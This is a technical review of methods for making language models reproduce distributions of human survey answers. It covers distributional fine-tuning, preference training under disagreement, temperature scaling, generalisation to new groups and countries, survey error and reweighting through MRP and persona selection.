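In *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, Huang, Li and Shao (2025) tried to do better than the sample by training a model on how answers change from one group to another. They assumed a model can learn that younger people like sports cars more than older people do, even though it may not accurately estimate how many people like them.

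The first stage fine-tunes the model towards the sample's distribution for each group. A group is everyone who gave the same answers to five or six background questions. The loss printed in the paper is reverse KL, since it puts the model's probabilities first. This loss is infinite whenever the model gives any probability to an option that nobody in the group chose, which happens often in small groups. The actual training may therefore have smoothed the sample's shares or used forward KL.

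The second stage takes pairs of groups that differ in one attribute, such as rural and urban women of the same age and politics. The program orders the answers predicted for each group from lowest to highest and compares them at the same rank. If the answer a tenth of the way up is 3 for urban women and 5 for rural women, the shift at that rank is 2. The program estimates each shift from all the pairs that differ in the same way and applies it to one group's distribution to get a target for the other. It then corrects only the prediction for the smaller group, whose sample is less reliable.

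The researchers tested this on 20 questions from each of five surveys. They used 1,000 to 4,000 human respondents for training and treated the full survey as the truth. The table gives average Wasserstein distances for Qwen3-4B, measured in steps on the answer scale.

| Method | Distance from the full survey |
|---|---|
| Prompt without training | 0.808 |
| Training sample used as the estimate | 0.135 |
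| Ordinary distributional fine-tuning | 0.121 |
| Distribution Shift Alignment | 0.106 |

Most of the improvement over prompting comes simply from having the human sample. Still, Distribution Shift Alignment was closer to the truth than the sample in 94 to 99% of groups, depending on the survey, while ordinary fine-tuning did so in 48 to 63%. Huang and colleagues estimate that Distribution Shift Alignment needs 53 to 69% less human data for the same accuracy. A conventional regression that uses data from larger groups to improve estimates for small ones would be harder to beat, but the main comparisons don't include one.

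The method assumes that an attribute has the same effect whatever a person's other attributes are. If moving to a city changes the views of young people but not of old people, the pooled shift will be wrong for both. Huang and colleagues report that the method works even when attributes are correlated, and that it stayed accurate for groups missing from the training sample. But pooling would distort the views of a minority that doesn't follow the general pattern.

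The learned shifts also help less in new populations. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the method reduced the distance by 21% for new World Values Survey questions in countries from the training data, by 12% for questions from the training data in new African countries, and by 8% when both the questions and the countries were new.

### Preference training when people disagree

Chat models usually learn from pairs of responses, one of which a rater preferred. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other, compared with the starting model. If raters disagree about a pair, it appears in the data more than once, with some copies marking one response as preferred and some marking the other.

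DPO can exaggerate the majority preference even if the training data represent everyone fairly. Suppose a model gives two responses with probabilities of 55% and 45%, and raters prefer the first in 55% of comparisons. The loss is lowest when βΔ = log(0.55/0.45), where Δ is the change in the log odds of the two responses and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original distribution. With β at 0.1, Δ is 2.0, which multiplies the odds by about 7.4. Training therefore moves the probabilities from 55% and 45%, which matched the raters' preferences, to about 90% and 10%.

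*No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that separates an opinion from the text expressing it. The model first generates a token for an opinion, then writes a response that expresses that opinion. One part of the loss trains the probabilities of the opinion tokens to match the group's distribution of opinions. The other part applies DPO to the response with the opinion held fixed, so the preferences of a policy's supporters and opponents no longer push the probability of the same response in opposite directions.

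Their main test used survey answers from three countries, and GPT-3.5 wrote the text for each opinion. The table gives Pythia-2.8B's results as Jensen–Shannon distances, which are 0 for identical distributions.

| Country | Fine-tuning | Fine-tuning, then DPO | Fine-tuning, then group-distribution training |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
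| South Africa | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO nearly tripled the error left by fine-tuning. When Yao and colleagues used each part of the new loss alone, only the part that matches the group's distribution brought the opinions closer to the target, so the improvement in spread comes from a distributional target much like the one in the previous methods. The models were small and already old in 2024, and each group needed a separate model. *PolyAlign* (2026) keeps DPO's loss but adds a term that favours preferred responses that are also close to human ones in the same category.

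### Restoring spread after post-training

The methods above fit models to particular groups. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tried to teach models to follow whatever distribution a prompt describes. They collected more than 90 tasks with no single right answer, such as giving an opinion, writing a poem in a set form or drawing random numbers.

A training example normally consists of a task description followed by several outputs in random order, but a fifth of the examples omit the description. The loss counts only the outputs. Since the model can't predict which output comes first, it does best by spreading its probability over everything that fits the description. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones. In many examples all the outputs come from one person, so the model learns to predict someone's next answer from their previous ones. Training passes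 over the data only once, which makes it harder for the model to memorise individual answers.

The researchers applied Spectrum Tuning to base models from Google, Alibaba and Meta, then compared the results with the original models and the companies' own instruction-following versions. On seven datasets not used in training, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence (the square of the distance used above) was 0.228 for the instruction-following models, 0.083 for the base models and 0.069 after Spectrum Tuning. Spectrum Tuning did better than the base model in ten of 21 comparisons, equally well in ten and worse in one.

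It therefore avoids most of the damage from ordinary post-training but matches people only slightly better than a base model does. Its clearer advantage is that the model answers in the requested form. Base models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put over 90% on them. On general ability tests, the tuned models performed about as well as base models and worse than instruction-following models.

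Sorensen and colleagues isolated the effect of the target by using the same method to train models on two sets of 3,900 examples. With tasks that mostly have one correct answer, the divergence rose to 0.111, worse than in the untouched base models, compared with 0.086 for tasks with many valid answers. Training on data with one right answer can therefore reduce the match to human distributions, even when the method was designed to preserve it.

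### Temperature scaling against fine-tuning

If a model's only fault is too little spread in its answers, raising the temperature may be enough, and it takes less work than training. A language model gives each option a raw score z and converts the scores to probabilities proportional to exp(z/τ), where τ is the temperature. A higher temperature makes the probabilities more even.

Temperature can't change which option is more likely, because dividing two scores by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. If people split 55 to 45 and the model splits 20 to 80, raising the temperature moves the model toward 50 to 50 but never past it.

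*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) compared temperature scaling with fine-tuning on OpinionQA in Llama-3.2-1B Instruct, a small post-trained model. The fine-tuning minimized cross-entropy against the full distribution of human responses, which is equivalent to minimizing forward KL.

| Method | Mean Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| Untreated model | 0.22 |
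| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| Fine-tuning, training questions | 0.12 |
| Fine-tuning, held-out questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires knowing its true answers, so the method isn't usable, but it shows that changing only the spread could remove at most about half the error. Fine-tuning removed nearly as much on questions whose answers were not used in training. A single temperature for all questions is a realistic alternative, but its distance of 0.17 is close to the 0.178 that Suh and colleagues report for a uniform guess on part of OpinionQA. If the two studies scale the distance in the same way, a single temperature mainly reduced the model's overconfidence and left its predictions little better than a uniform guess.

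Jo also trained the model on one topic at a time and tested it on seven others, using additional Pew surveys. The model improved on almost every combination, and most when it was trained on COVID-19 or politics and tested on trust in institutions. Jo concludes that transfer depends on how closely the topics are related. But some of the improvement may come from an overconfident model learning to spread its answers, which any topic can teach, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

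Open-ended answers were much harder. Jo used 8,714 questions from the game show *Family Feud*, where 100 people answer prompts such as "Besides books, name something people read" (49 said magazines and 43 newspapers). Because an answer can span several tokens, Jo trained the model to match a tree that gave the correct probabilities for each next token. To test the model, Jo generated 100 answers per question, grouped those with similar meanings and compared the groups with the human answers. Fine-tuning reduced the total variation distance on held-out questions from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions where none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

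The side effects differed between the two tasks. After training on OpinionQA, the model became less accurate and less certain in almost all of the 15 subjects shown from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its conversation didn't noticeably change. Training on *Family Feud* improved its MMLU results but damaged its longer writing. The model stopped partway through about one in three stories and told jokes without their punchlines. Jo suggests explanations but didn't test them, and the only model tested had a billion parameters, so it's unclear whether larger ones would have the same problems. Researchers can avoid these side effects by using the fine-tuned model only for surveys.

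### Where the target comes from

All of these losses need a distribution to compare the model with. *Beyond Mode Collapse* says the main obstacle to using forward KL in training models to reason is that there is no practical way to sample from the ideal distribution of solutions. For public opinion, people's recorded survey answers provide the samples.

If nobody has surveyed a group, p(a) in the forward KL formula is unknown. A researcher could fill it in from neighbouring groups, as Distribution Shift Alignment does, or with another model's estimate. Training would then fit the model to that guess, so even a loss of zero would not show that the model matched the group's real answers.

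## How far does fine-tuning on survey answers reach?

A fine-tuned model is most useful for questions and groups that no survey has covered, so it has to be tested on answers it wasn't trained on. Three large studies did this with American opinion polls, a survey of 65 countries, and data from 210 social-science experiments.

### New questions for American groups

Suh and colleagues built SubPOP, a dataset for training models on response distributions. Its 3,229 training questions come from 53 polls of Pew's American Trends Panel. For each question, SubPOP gives the answers of 22 groups, each defined by a single trait such as region, education, income, party or religion. The researchers trained four base models on it with the forward KL loss.

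They then tested the models on about 500 contentious questions from OpinionQA, which come from 14 other Pew polls. Some of those polls covered themes, such as guns, that no training poll covered. Twelve of the 14 came before the training polls, so this wasn't a test of forecasting. A second test used 133 questions from the 2022 General Social Survey. This test is stricter because a different organisation runs that survey with different respondents, whereas the same Pew panel members may have answered both the training and the OpinionQA questions.

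The table gives Wasserstein distances on a 0-to-1 scale. The prompt columns show the best result from several ways of prompting the untrained model.

| Model | OpinionQA, best prompt | OpinionQA, tuned | General Social Survey, best prompt | General Social Survey, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.173 | 0.106 | 0.206 | 0.121 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.170 | 0.102 | 0.194 | 0.113 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.153 | 0.096 | 0.175 | 0.115 |
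| Llama-3-70B | 0.138 | 0.094 | 0.160 | 0.096 |
| Uniform guess | 0.178 | | 0.208 | |
| Resampled real respondents | 0.031 | | 0.033 | |

Suh and colleagues report a reduction of 32 to 46% on OpinionQA, but the distances in the table imply reductions of 32 to 40% on OpinionQA and 34 to 42% on the General Social Survey. With either OpinionQA figure, the improvement carried over almost fully to a different survey. Another baseline, which pools models trained on different communities' writing, scored 0.285 on OpinionQA, worse than a uniform guess.

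The tuned models are still only about halfway from a uniform guess to the accuracy of a repeat survey. Even the best is three times as far from the human answers as a random resample of the same respondents. The models improved much more on some topics than on others. Llama-2-7B's distance fell from 0.159 to 0.053 for a poll on trust in science, but only from 0.191 to 0.145 for the one on guns.

Starting from a base model also helped with the new survey. After the same training, a chat version of Llama-2-7B did almost as well as the base version on OpinionQA (0.109 against 0.106) but clearly worse on the General Social Survey (0.148 against 0.121).

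More data would help, but slowly. Training on a random quarter of SubPOP gave 72 to 78% of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues extend this trend to estimate that 25 times more data, or about 80,000 questions, would bring Mistral-7B from 0.096 to 0.07. Pew runs roughly 20 polls a year, so it would take more than 60 years to collect that many questions, although other pollsters' archives could supply many of them. If the trend held, reaching 0.031 would take over 10,000 times as much data. This extrapolation is rough at best because it rests on training sets that differ in size by only a factor of four.

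### Does the tuned model use the group's name?

A tuned model could improve for every group just by learning how Americans' answers are distributed overall. To check whether the group name in the prompt mattered, Suh and colleagues compared one group's human answers with the model's answers for another group. Among people, answers differ more as the gap in education grows. A model that uses the group name should show the same pattern, with its answers for high-school graduates closer to the answers of people with some college than to those of postgraduates.

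Before fine-tuning, Llama-2-7B showed no such pattern. After fine-tuning, it showed one much like the human pattern across six levels of education, although the training data had labels for only two of them. The results for age, party and ideology were similar. So the tuned model responds to the label, but the test doesn't show how much of the improvement depends on it.

The researchers also tested 23 groups whose labels were not in the training data. They measured how much of the gap between the model's original distance and that of resampled respondents the training had closed. The average was 43.1% for these groups and 46.7% for the 22 groups in the training data. These are some of Llama-2-7B's distances on OpinionQA:

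| Group | Label in training data | Before | After | Resampled respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 18–29 | no | 0.185 | 0.096 | 0.023 |
| Aged 65 and over | no | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 |
| No high-school diploma | yes | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.043 |
| Muslim | yes | 0.202 | 0.159 | 0.089 |
| Orthodox Christian | no | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.083 |
| "Other" race | no | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.050 |

Fine-tuning helped least for Orthodox Christians and people of "other" race, closing 30% and 28% of the gap. Suh and colleagues suspect that "other" covers people too varied for a model to infer their views from those of the named races.

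The averages of 43.1% and 46.7% are surprisingly close. If most of the improvement came from learning what each group thinks, the groups in the training data should be further ahead of the others. The small difference suggests that much of what the models learned applies to Americans in general.

### What "unseen group" means

Calling these groups unseen can mislead, because only their labels were missing from the training data. A 70-year-old Protestant woman from Texas counts towards the training distributions for women, Protestants and the South, so her answers helped train the model even though it was never trained on a distribution for people over 65. Most of the new education levels also fall between the two used in training, and "very conservative" is only slightly beyond "conservative".

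A population absent from every survey is a much harder case, because the training data includes none of its answers and it may differ from the surveyed groups in ways that their answers don't reveal. The success with new age bands shows that a model can work out a familiar population's answers under an unfamiliar label, but it is weak evidence that the model could predict the answers of a population that has never been surveyed.

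The results are more encouraging for people without a high-school diploma, who probably write less of the text that language models train on. Fine-tuning reduced the distance for them from 0.161 to 0.101 on OpinionQA and from 0.191 to 0.129 on the General Social Survey. But they were one of the 22 training groups, and they made up 5.2% of respondents in one of Pew's polls, which was enough to give the model a distribution for every question. So surveys can supply information about people who write little, if those people take part.

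### New countries are easier than new questions

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) set a harder test by leaving whole countries out of training. They trained seven models, again with forward KL, on answers from 46 countries to about 150 World Values Survey questions. They then tested the models on eight African countries, on eleven medium-GDP countries (two of them also among the eight), and on about 60 new questions about politics.

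They measured similarity as one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, so 1 means identical distributions. As a control, they replaced the country's name in the prompt with a random one. The table gives the results for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Untuned | Tuned, random country name | Tuned, correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar questions, African countries | 0.650 | 0.826 | 0.881 |
| Familiar questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.657 | 0.833 | 0.890 |
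| New questions, training countries | 0.585 | 0.756 | 0.777 |
| New questions, African countries | 0.589 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| New questions, medium-GDP countries | 0.584 | 0.764 | 0.784 |

The tuned model did well on new countries when it had learned how other countries answered the same questions. It did much worse on new questions, and no better for the countries it had trained on than for the others. Learning how Germans answer 150 questions apparently didn't help it much to predict how they would answer a new one.

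The control shows that most of the gain depended little on the country. With a random country name, the model kept 82% of its average improvement over the untuned version. By the same calculation, the other six models kept 47 to 90%. Cao and colleagues describe the tuned models as more sensitive to the country and say that random names lowered the score by 16.7%, but their results show drops of only 2 to 5%. Answers from all the models, tuned or not, also varied less from country to country than people's answers do.

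For a country that no survey has reached, fine-tuning on answers from other countries will probably make a simulation look much more like a human population, because it teaches the model how people's answers usually spread across the options. A smaller part of the gain will reflect the country itself, and that part depends on what the model already knew about it.

It is hard to tell which countries gained least, because Cao and colleagues give country results mainly as charts and report how often the model picked the most common human answer. On new questions, the model did especially badly for Egypt and Tunisia and was also weak for Thailand and Mexico. On familiar questions, its highest scores among the African countries were for Ethiopia and Nigeria, at close to 80%.

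The gains extended to another survey. On questions from Pew's Global Attitudes Survey, tuning raised the same model's similarity from 0.617 to 0.767 for ten of the training countries and from 0.613 to 0.755 for the medium-GDP countries.

### Learning from experiments

In a typical survey experiment, researchers show randomly chosen participants different texts or images and then ask them all the same questions. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces SocSci210, a dataset of 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 such experiments, all with nationally representative American samples. A model trained on this dataset learns to produce each participant's answer from their demographic details, what they read or saw, and the question.

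They trained two post-trained models on 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. These are the average Wasserstein distances:

| Model | Distance in new experiments |
|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.203 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, direct prompt | 0.205 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, reasoning first | 0.166 |
| GPT-4o, direct prompt | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o, with five example answers | 0.161 |
| Llama3-8B, tuned | 0.153 |
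| Qwen2.5-14B, tuned | 0.151 |
| Resampled real participants | 0.125 |

Tuning reduced Qwen's distance from human answers by 26% compared with prompting the untuned model directly, but direct prompting did no better than a uniform guess. Asking the untuned model to reason first achieved most of the same reduction. The tuned model's lead over GPT-4o shrank from 13% to 6% when GPT-4o was given example answers.

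As the distributions improved, predictions for individuals got worse. Qwen's score for individual answers, which gives partial credit for near misses, fell from 72.9 to 69.5. This isn't necessarily a fault, because the score can favor a model that gets the distribution wrong. If five of ten people with the same profile answer 0, two answer 1 and three answer 2, a model that always predicts 1 scores 60, while one that draws answers in exactly the right proportions scores 54. Tuning also restored the variety of answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation was 0.192 for people, 0.154 for GPT-4o and 0.195 for the tuned Llama model.

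Kolluri and colleagues also left parts of experiments out of the training data. After Llama3-8B trained on three-quarters of the experimental conditions (the different things participants read or saw), its distance from the human answers in the remaining conditions fell from 0.219 to 0.063. A resample of the participants was further away, at 0.090. But a new condition is easy to predict if it hardly changes people's answers, because the model has already trained on nearly the same answers from the other conditions. New questions were again harder to predict. When the researchers left out questions instead, the distance fell only from 0.224 to 0.114, compared with 0.086 for a resample.

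In new experiments with Llama3-8B, tuning reduced the distance by an average of 28.5% across demographic groups, but the benefit was uneven. The distance fell by only 8.7% for people who lean Democratic, 10.8% for the very liberal and 12.7% for the very conservative. It fell by 15.4% for households without a telephone and 16.6% for people living in boats, vans or similar, two groups that are also hard for pollsters to reach. But it fell by 69.8% for people with incomes under $5,000, so being poor didn't reduce the benefit. The comparison doesn't account for chance error, which is larger in small groups, so the exact ranking may not mean much.

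### Later studies

Studies since mid-2025 have repeated the basic result. Jo's small model improved on held-out OpinionQA questions, although these came from the same collection of polls as the training questions. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that models tuned on survey data beat general-purpose models on three survey datasets, including the General Social Survey, and that a tuned Qwen2.5-7B had the lowest Wasserstein distance.

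The language model may not be the reason fine-tuning works. *Graph-Based Alternatives to LLMs for Human Simulation* (2025) compared fine-tuned language models with a graph neural network, a model that learns from a network of connections. The graph model scored 57.00% and the best fine-tuned language models 56.76%, while the best prompting result, from Gemini 3 Flash, was 52.78%. So for questions with fixed answers, the survey data may matter more than what the language model learned from text.

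*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) presents the most direct challenge, reporting that training on survey answers can reduce the variety of simulated answers, especially outside the West. Ziaei trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions from twelve countries and tested them on six others. Each prompt described one respondent in about 60 words, including the person's religion, trust in others and general values.

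The most accurate model was a 70-billion-parameter chat model that Ziaei trained further with DPO. In each training pair, the preferred answer came from the respondent described, and the rejected one came from someone with different demographics. Exact matches rose from 49.7 to 57.9%, and the Wasserstein distance fell from 0.69 to 0.55 steps. But the standard deviation of the model's answers fell from 64 to 50% of the human figure. Its answers had 70 to 87% of the human spread in the five Western countries but only 11% in Nigeria.

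Ziaei estimates that even the best possible single guess for each description would keep only about 31% of the human standard deviation. The model's answers for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya kept an even smaller share, so they missed differences that could have been predicted from the descriptions. On whether a man may be justified in beating his wife, the model answered "never" for all 1,544 respondents. Kenyan respondents' answers averaged 3.44 on a ten-point scale where 1 means never.

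This inequality appeared when the model's developers first trained it to follow instructions, and training on survey answers then widened it. Before either step, the base model's answers varied slightly too much, and equally in Western and other countries. The base model was also slightly closer to the human distributions than the survey-trained one, at 0.52 steps, but the difference is well within the margin of error.

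These results are stronger evidence against training on single answers than against SubPOP's method, because none of Ziaei's models used a loss that compares whole distributions. One reward scheme gave a higher reward for answers that were common in the respondent's country, but like other rewards it favoured a single answer, and the model's spread fell to 21%. The main tests used only the model's most likely answer. Random sampling hardly changed the results for the two DPO models, but Ziaei didn't try it with the model trained by ordinary fine-tuning, which is closer to Kolluri and colleagues' method. The study also covered only six questions, and all the prompts were in English. Still, the Nigerian result is a good reason to check spread separately for each country, since both accuracy and distance had improved overall.

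### What surveys leave out

A model fine-tuned on survey answers learns the survey's errors along with people's opinions. Testing it on another survey often won't reveal those errors, because both surveys may share them.

Refusal to take part is probably the most serious problem. Suppose half of a group trusts the government, and 60% of those who trust it agree to an interview, compared with 30% of those who don't. The survey will find that 67% trust the government. A model trained on this result learns 67%, and a test against a second survey with the same pattern of refusals will show a perfect match. Suh and colleagues calculated the human distributions using Pew's weights, which adjust for differences in who responds. But weights based on age, education and similar traits can't correct for different response rates among people who share those traits.

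Other people are never asked, because they are missing from the sampling frame, the list or procedure from which a survey draws its respondents. A survey of households, for example, misses people in prisons and on the streets. If their views differ from those of the people interviewed, neither more interviews of the same kind nor a larger model will help. Whole countries can be missing too. Cao and colleagues left Egypt out of the fine-tuning data and could then check their models' predictions because Egyptians had answered the survey. A model would still produce a distribution for a country outside the survey, but there would be no answers to check it against.

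Translation can also introduce error. Respondents to the World Values Survey answer in their own languages, but Cao and colleagues mostly trained and tested their models on English wording. If the word for "somewhat" is stronger in one language than in another, the model will learn the resulting difference in answers as a difference in opinion. They also trained models on a Chinese version of the survey, using a language model to translate the questions missing from it. Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 0.816 in Chinese and 0.823 in English. The similar scores show that the model can handle prompts in either language, but not that respondents in different countries understood the questions the same way.

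Finally, the models learn to choose among answers that survey designers wrote. Someone who would have said "it depends" has to pick the nearest option or decline. SubPOP keeps "refused" as an option, so a model can learn which groups decline more often. Cao and colleagues removed such answers because they were rare. Removing them is reasonable for an average over 65 countries, but where people are afraid to criticise their government, those who decline may hold the views that are missing from the results. SubPOP also leaves out questions with more than ten options, and Kolluri and colleagues kept only yes-or-no questions and ordered scales. Good results on these questions don't show that a model can predict what people would say in their own words. Jo's small model improved far less when the answers were open-ended.

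## When does reweighting recover a population?

Pollsters usually correct for missing people by reweighting, which counts some respondents more than others so that group shares match the target population. It needs no training or new answers, only the population's make-up, usually from a census. In a simulation, reweighting corrects errors from simulating the wrong mix of people, but not errors in how the model answers for each kind of person.

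### A sample with too many graduates

The simplest form of reweighting is post-stratification. A researcher divides the population into cells, such as graduates and non-graduates, estimates the average answer in each cell, and then averages the cells by their size in the population:

estimate = Σ N(j) × y(j) / Σ N(j)

where N(j) is the number of people in cell j of the population and y(j) is the estimated answer in that cell.

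Suppose 90% of a pool of 1,000 respondents are graduates, compared with 40% of the population. Suppose also that 70% of graduates and 30% of non-graduates say yes. The raw estimate is 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 30 = 66%. Post-stratification gives 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 30 = 46%, which matches the population.

This is the same as counting each graduate 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times and each non-graduate 0.6/0.1 = 6 times. The estimate is less precise because 60% of it now comes from only 100 non-graduates. Its effective sample size, the number of equally weighted answers that would give the same precision, is (Σw)²/Σw², where w is each person's weight. Here it is about 265. The 95% margin of error grows from about 3 points to 5.5, which is worth accepting to remove an error of 20 points.

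A simulation can avoid this loss of precision, because the researcher can generate 600 non-graduates instead of counting 100 of them six times.

### The Xbox polls

In 1936, the *Literary Digest*, an American magazine, predicted a landslide for the Republican presidential candidate from more than two million mailed responses. Most came from its own subscribers and from owners of cars and telephones, and Franklin Roosevelt won all but two states. Pollsters then largely abandoned unrepresentative samples. *Forecasting elections with non-representative polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) showed that weighting can sometimes correct the skew in such samples.

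The data came from an opt-in poll on the Xbox gaming platform during the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election, with 750,148 interviews of 345,858 people. Men made up 93% of the sample but 47% of voters, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but 19% of voters. The raw answers suggested a landslide for Mitt Romney, but Barack Obama won with 52% of the two-party vote.

The researchers divided voters by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote, which gave 176,256 cells, with about two respondents per cell on average. Many cells must have had none, so cell averages would have been useless. They used multilevel regression and post-stratification (MRP) instead.

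In the regression step, a model estimates a separate effect on the vote for each category, such as being a woman, being 65 or over, or living in Ohio. It pulls effects based on few respondents towards the average, then adds up the effects that apply to each cell. The estimate for older women in Ohio therefore draws on responses from other women, other older people and other Ohioans. The second step is ordinary post-stratification with these estimates. Wang and colleagues took the cell sizes from exit polls of 101,638 voters in 2008, so they used only information available before the 2012 election, although they published the analysis afterwards.

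The adjusted estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 points of the national result, and the average error across the states and Washington, D.C., was 2.5 points. For women aged 65 and over, who are not typical Xbox players, the method estimated 49.5% support for Obama, against 48.5% in the 2012 exit poll. But it overestimated his support among white moderates by 7 points.

This is strong evidence that a sample doesn't have to resemble the population. But the cells included party and previous vote, which predict a person's vote very well, and few survey questions have predictors this good. People who share a party and a voting history differ much less in how they vote, so a shortage of women or older people distorts the estimate less.

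### Cells with nobody in them

Post-stratification requires overlap, which means that every group in the target population has some members in the data. If the pool in the example had 1,000 graduates and no non-graduates, the weight for non-graduates would be 0.6/0, and any weighting of the two groups would give 70%. The true figure could be anything from 28%, if no non-graduates say yes, to 88%, if all of them do, and questioning more graduates wouldn't narrow that range.

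MRP still gives an estimate for an empty cell, but it relies on data from the other cells and assumes that the same effects apply. *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates* (Kim, 2026) tests how well this works with a Korean media survey. Kim divided people into 14 groups by sex and age and estimated the share of each group that used each of six online services, such as YouTube and messaging apps. In one test, the human sample left out the group being estimated. The table gives average errors in percentage points.

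| Human respondents | Multilevel model, group sampled | Multilevel model, group left out | Simulated figure as starting point, group left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.76 | 11.09 | 14.42 |
| 800 | 3.02 | 4.59 | 14.43 |

The multilevel model estimated missing groups fairly well once it had enough people from other groups to estimate how use changes with age. The estimates in the last column combine the share of users that a language model simulated for each group with human answers from that group. Each estimate is (y + κp)/(n + κ), where y is the number of users among the group's n human respondents, p is the simulated share, and κ is the number of respondents that the simulated share counts for. If a group has no human respondents, y and n are 0 and the estimate is always p, however many people in other groups answer. The error was larger than if Kim had given every group the overall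 average (12.09 with 800 respondents).

The simulated figures were more useful as a predictor inside the multilevel model, where data from the sampled groups determine how much influence the figures have. With 50 respondents, adding Gemini's figures cut the error for missing groups from 11.09 to 8.33, and adding those of EXAONE, a Korean model, cut it to 10.26. A multilevel model that treated age and sex in more detail had an error of 9.86 without simulated data. So a simulation can contain some information about a missing group, but the benefit depended on the language model used, and Kim added these comparisons after the planned tests.

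A cell can also have enough personas but leave out most of the kinds of people it should represent. Kim's simulated teenagers were all 19 because the set of personas had nobody younger, while the survey's teenagers were aged 10 to 19 and only 15.5% of them were 19. The simulated figures differed from those of real 19-year-olds by 7.45 points and from those of all the teenagers by 11.84. The survey had only 75 people aged 19, so the exact gap is uncertain. But weighting the "teens" cell to its correct size would still leave it with only 19-year-olds.

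### Wrong answers inside a cell

The answers within each cell also have to be right. Suppose a simulation has the same 900 graduates and 100 non-graduates as before, and 70% of the graduates say yes, which is correct, but 60% of the non-graduates also say yes when the true figure is 30%. The raw estimate is 69%, and weighting lowers it to 0.4 × 70 + 0.6 × 60 = 64%, which is still 18 points above the true 46%.

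Tigre and Souto (2026), in *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?*, separate the two sources of error with a formula. For this example, it can be written as a sum over the cells:

true average − simulated average = Σ (population share − simulated share) × true answer + Σ simulated share × (true answer − simulated answer)

Before weighting, the first sum is −20 points because there are too many graduates, and the second is −3 because the non-graduates' answers are wrong. Weighting corrects the composition, which brings the first sum to 0, but the second becomes −18 because the non-graduates now count for six times as much.

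Weighting can even make the estimate worse. If 80% of the simulated non-graduates said yes, the raw estimate would be 71% and the weighted one 76%, further from the true 46%. The risk is greatest when the groups a simulation under-represents are also the ones it reproduces least accurately, because those groups get the largest weights.

Kim cites a test by Gordon and others (2026), who applied the same MRP procedure to simulated respondents and a human sample. Post-stratification did not change the remaining error in the simulated distributions. Correcting that error requires answers from real people. Wei and Zhu (2026) explain in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* that their version of such a correction makes estimates more precise but doesn't make an unrepresentative sample representative.

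### Choosing the mix of personas

Most simulations apply weights through the choice of personas, before the model answers anything. If a researcher takes personas from a representative survey, they already match the population on every trait the survey recorded, so weighting the answers by those traits adds nothing.

When a language model invents the personas, the mix of personas depends on the model. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) tested such personas on American election forecasts and opinion surveys, and reports that biases in how they were made can lead to large deviations from real results. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) recommends checking how well the personas in each group represent the people in that group before using the personas.

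Hu, Lian and colleagues (2025), in *Population-Aligned Persona Generation for LLM-based Social Simulation*, selected personas to match a population. They had a language model write more than 160,000 personas describing real people, based on those people's posts on Reddit, Twitter and blogs. A language model then answered a personality questionnaire as each persona, and the researchers compared its answers with those of a million people in 223 countries and regions.

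Each persona's weight was the density of human answers near its own answers, divided by the density of persona answers there. A persona whose answers were common among people but rare among personas got a high weight. Hu and colleagues kept the top 70% and then drew 5,000, favouring those whose answers were closest to the human answers matched to them by optimal transport, a method related to the Wasserstein distance. The table averages four measures of distance from human answers, where lower is better.

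| Persona set | Questionnaire used for matching | Three other questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing public set | 0.383 | 0.337 |
| 5,000 chosen at random from the pool | 0.263 | 0.239 |
| 5,000 matched to human answers | 0.186 | 0.226 |

Matching reduced the distance by 29% on the questionnaire used for matching but by only 5% on the others. On those, almost nine-tenths of the improvement over the best public set came from the persona pool, which drew on real people's writing. The small gain from matching on the other questionnaires makes sense because the method selects a persona when the model's answers for it look right, even if few people resemble that persona. This can hide the model's errors on one questionnaire without correcting them on another.

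The pool also excluded authors with fewer than six suitable posts, and reweighting cannot add people who never posted. To simulate particular groups, Hu and colleagues retrieved similar personas and had a language model rewrite them. For example, it turned a young Canadian adult who did yoga into Alex, a 16-year-old Californian on the school track team. Compared with the original pool, retrieval and rewriting reduced a Wasserstein-based distance by 34% for American teenagers, but by only 2% for East Asia, 5% for North America and 7% for Western Europe. Rewriting can add a persona for a missing group, but the language model has to supply the differences that come with being 16.

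### Learning the weights from data

Instead of taking the weights from a census, a researcher can have a program learn them from what people wrote. Bui, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Personas Language Models for Population Simulation*, write the probability of a response y to a prompt x as

p(y | x) = Σ π(k) × p(y | persona k, x)

where π(k) is the chance of using persona k and the chances add up to 1. They can vary with the prompt, since critics may write more of the reviews of an art-house film than of an action film. A second set of weights chooses a real text to show the model as an example. Training adjusts both sets of weights to make the recorded human responses as likely as possible, while the language model itself stays unchanged.

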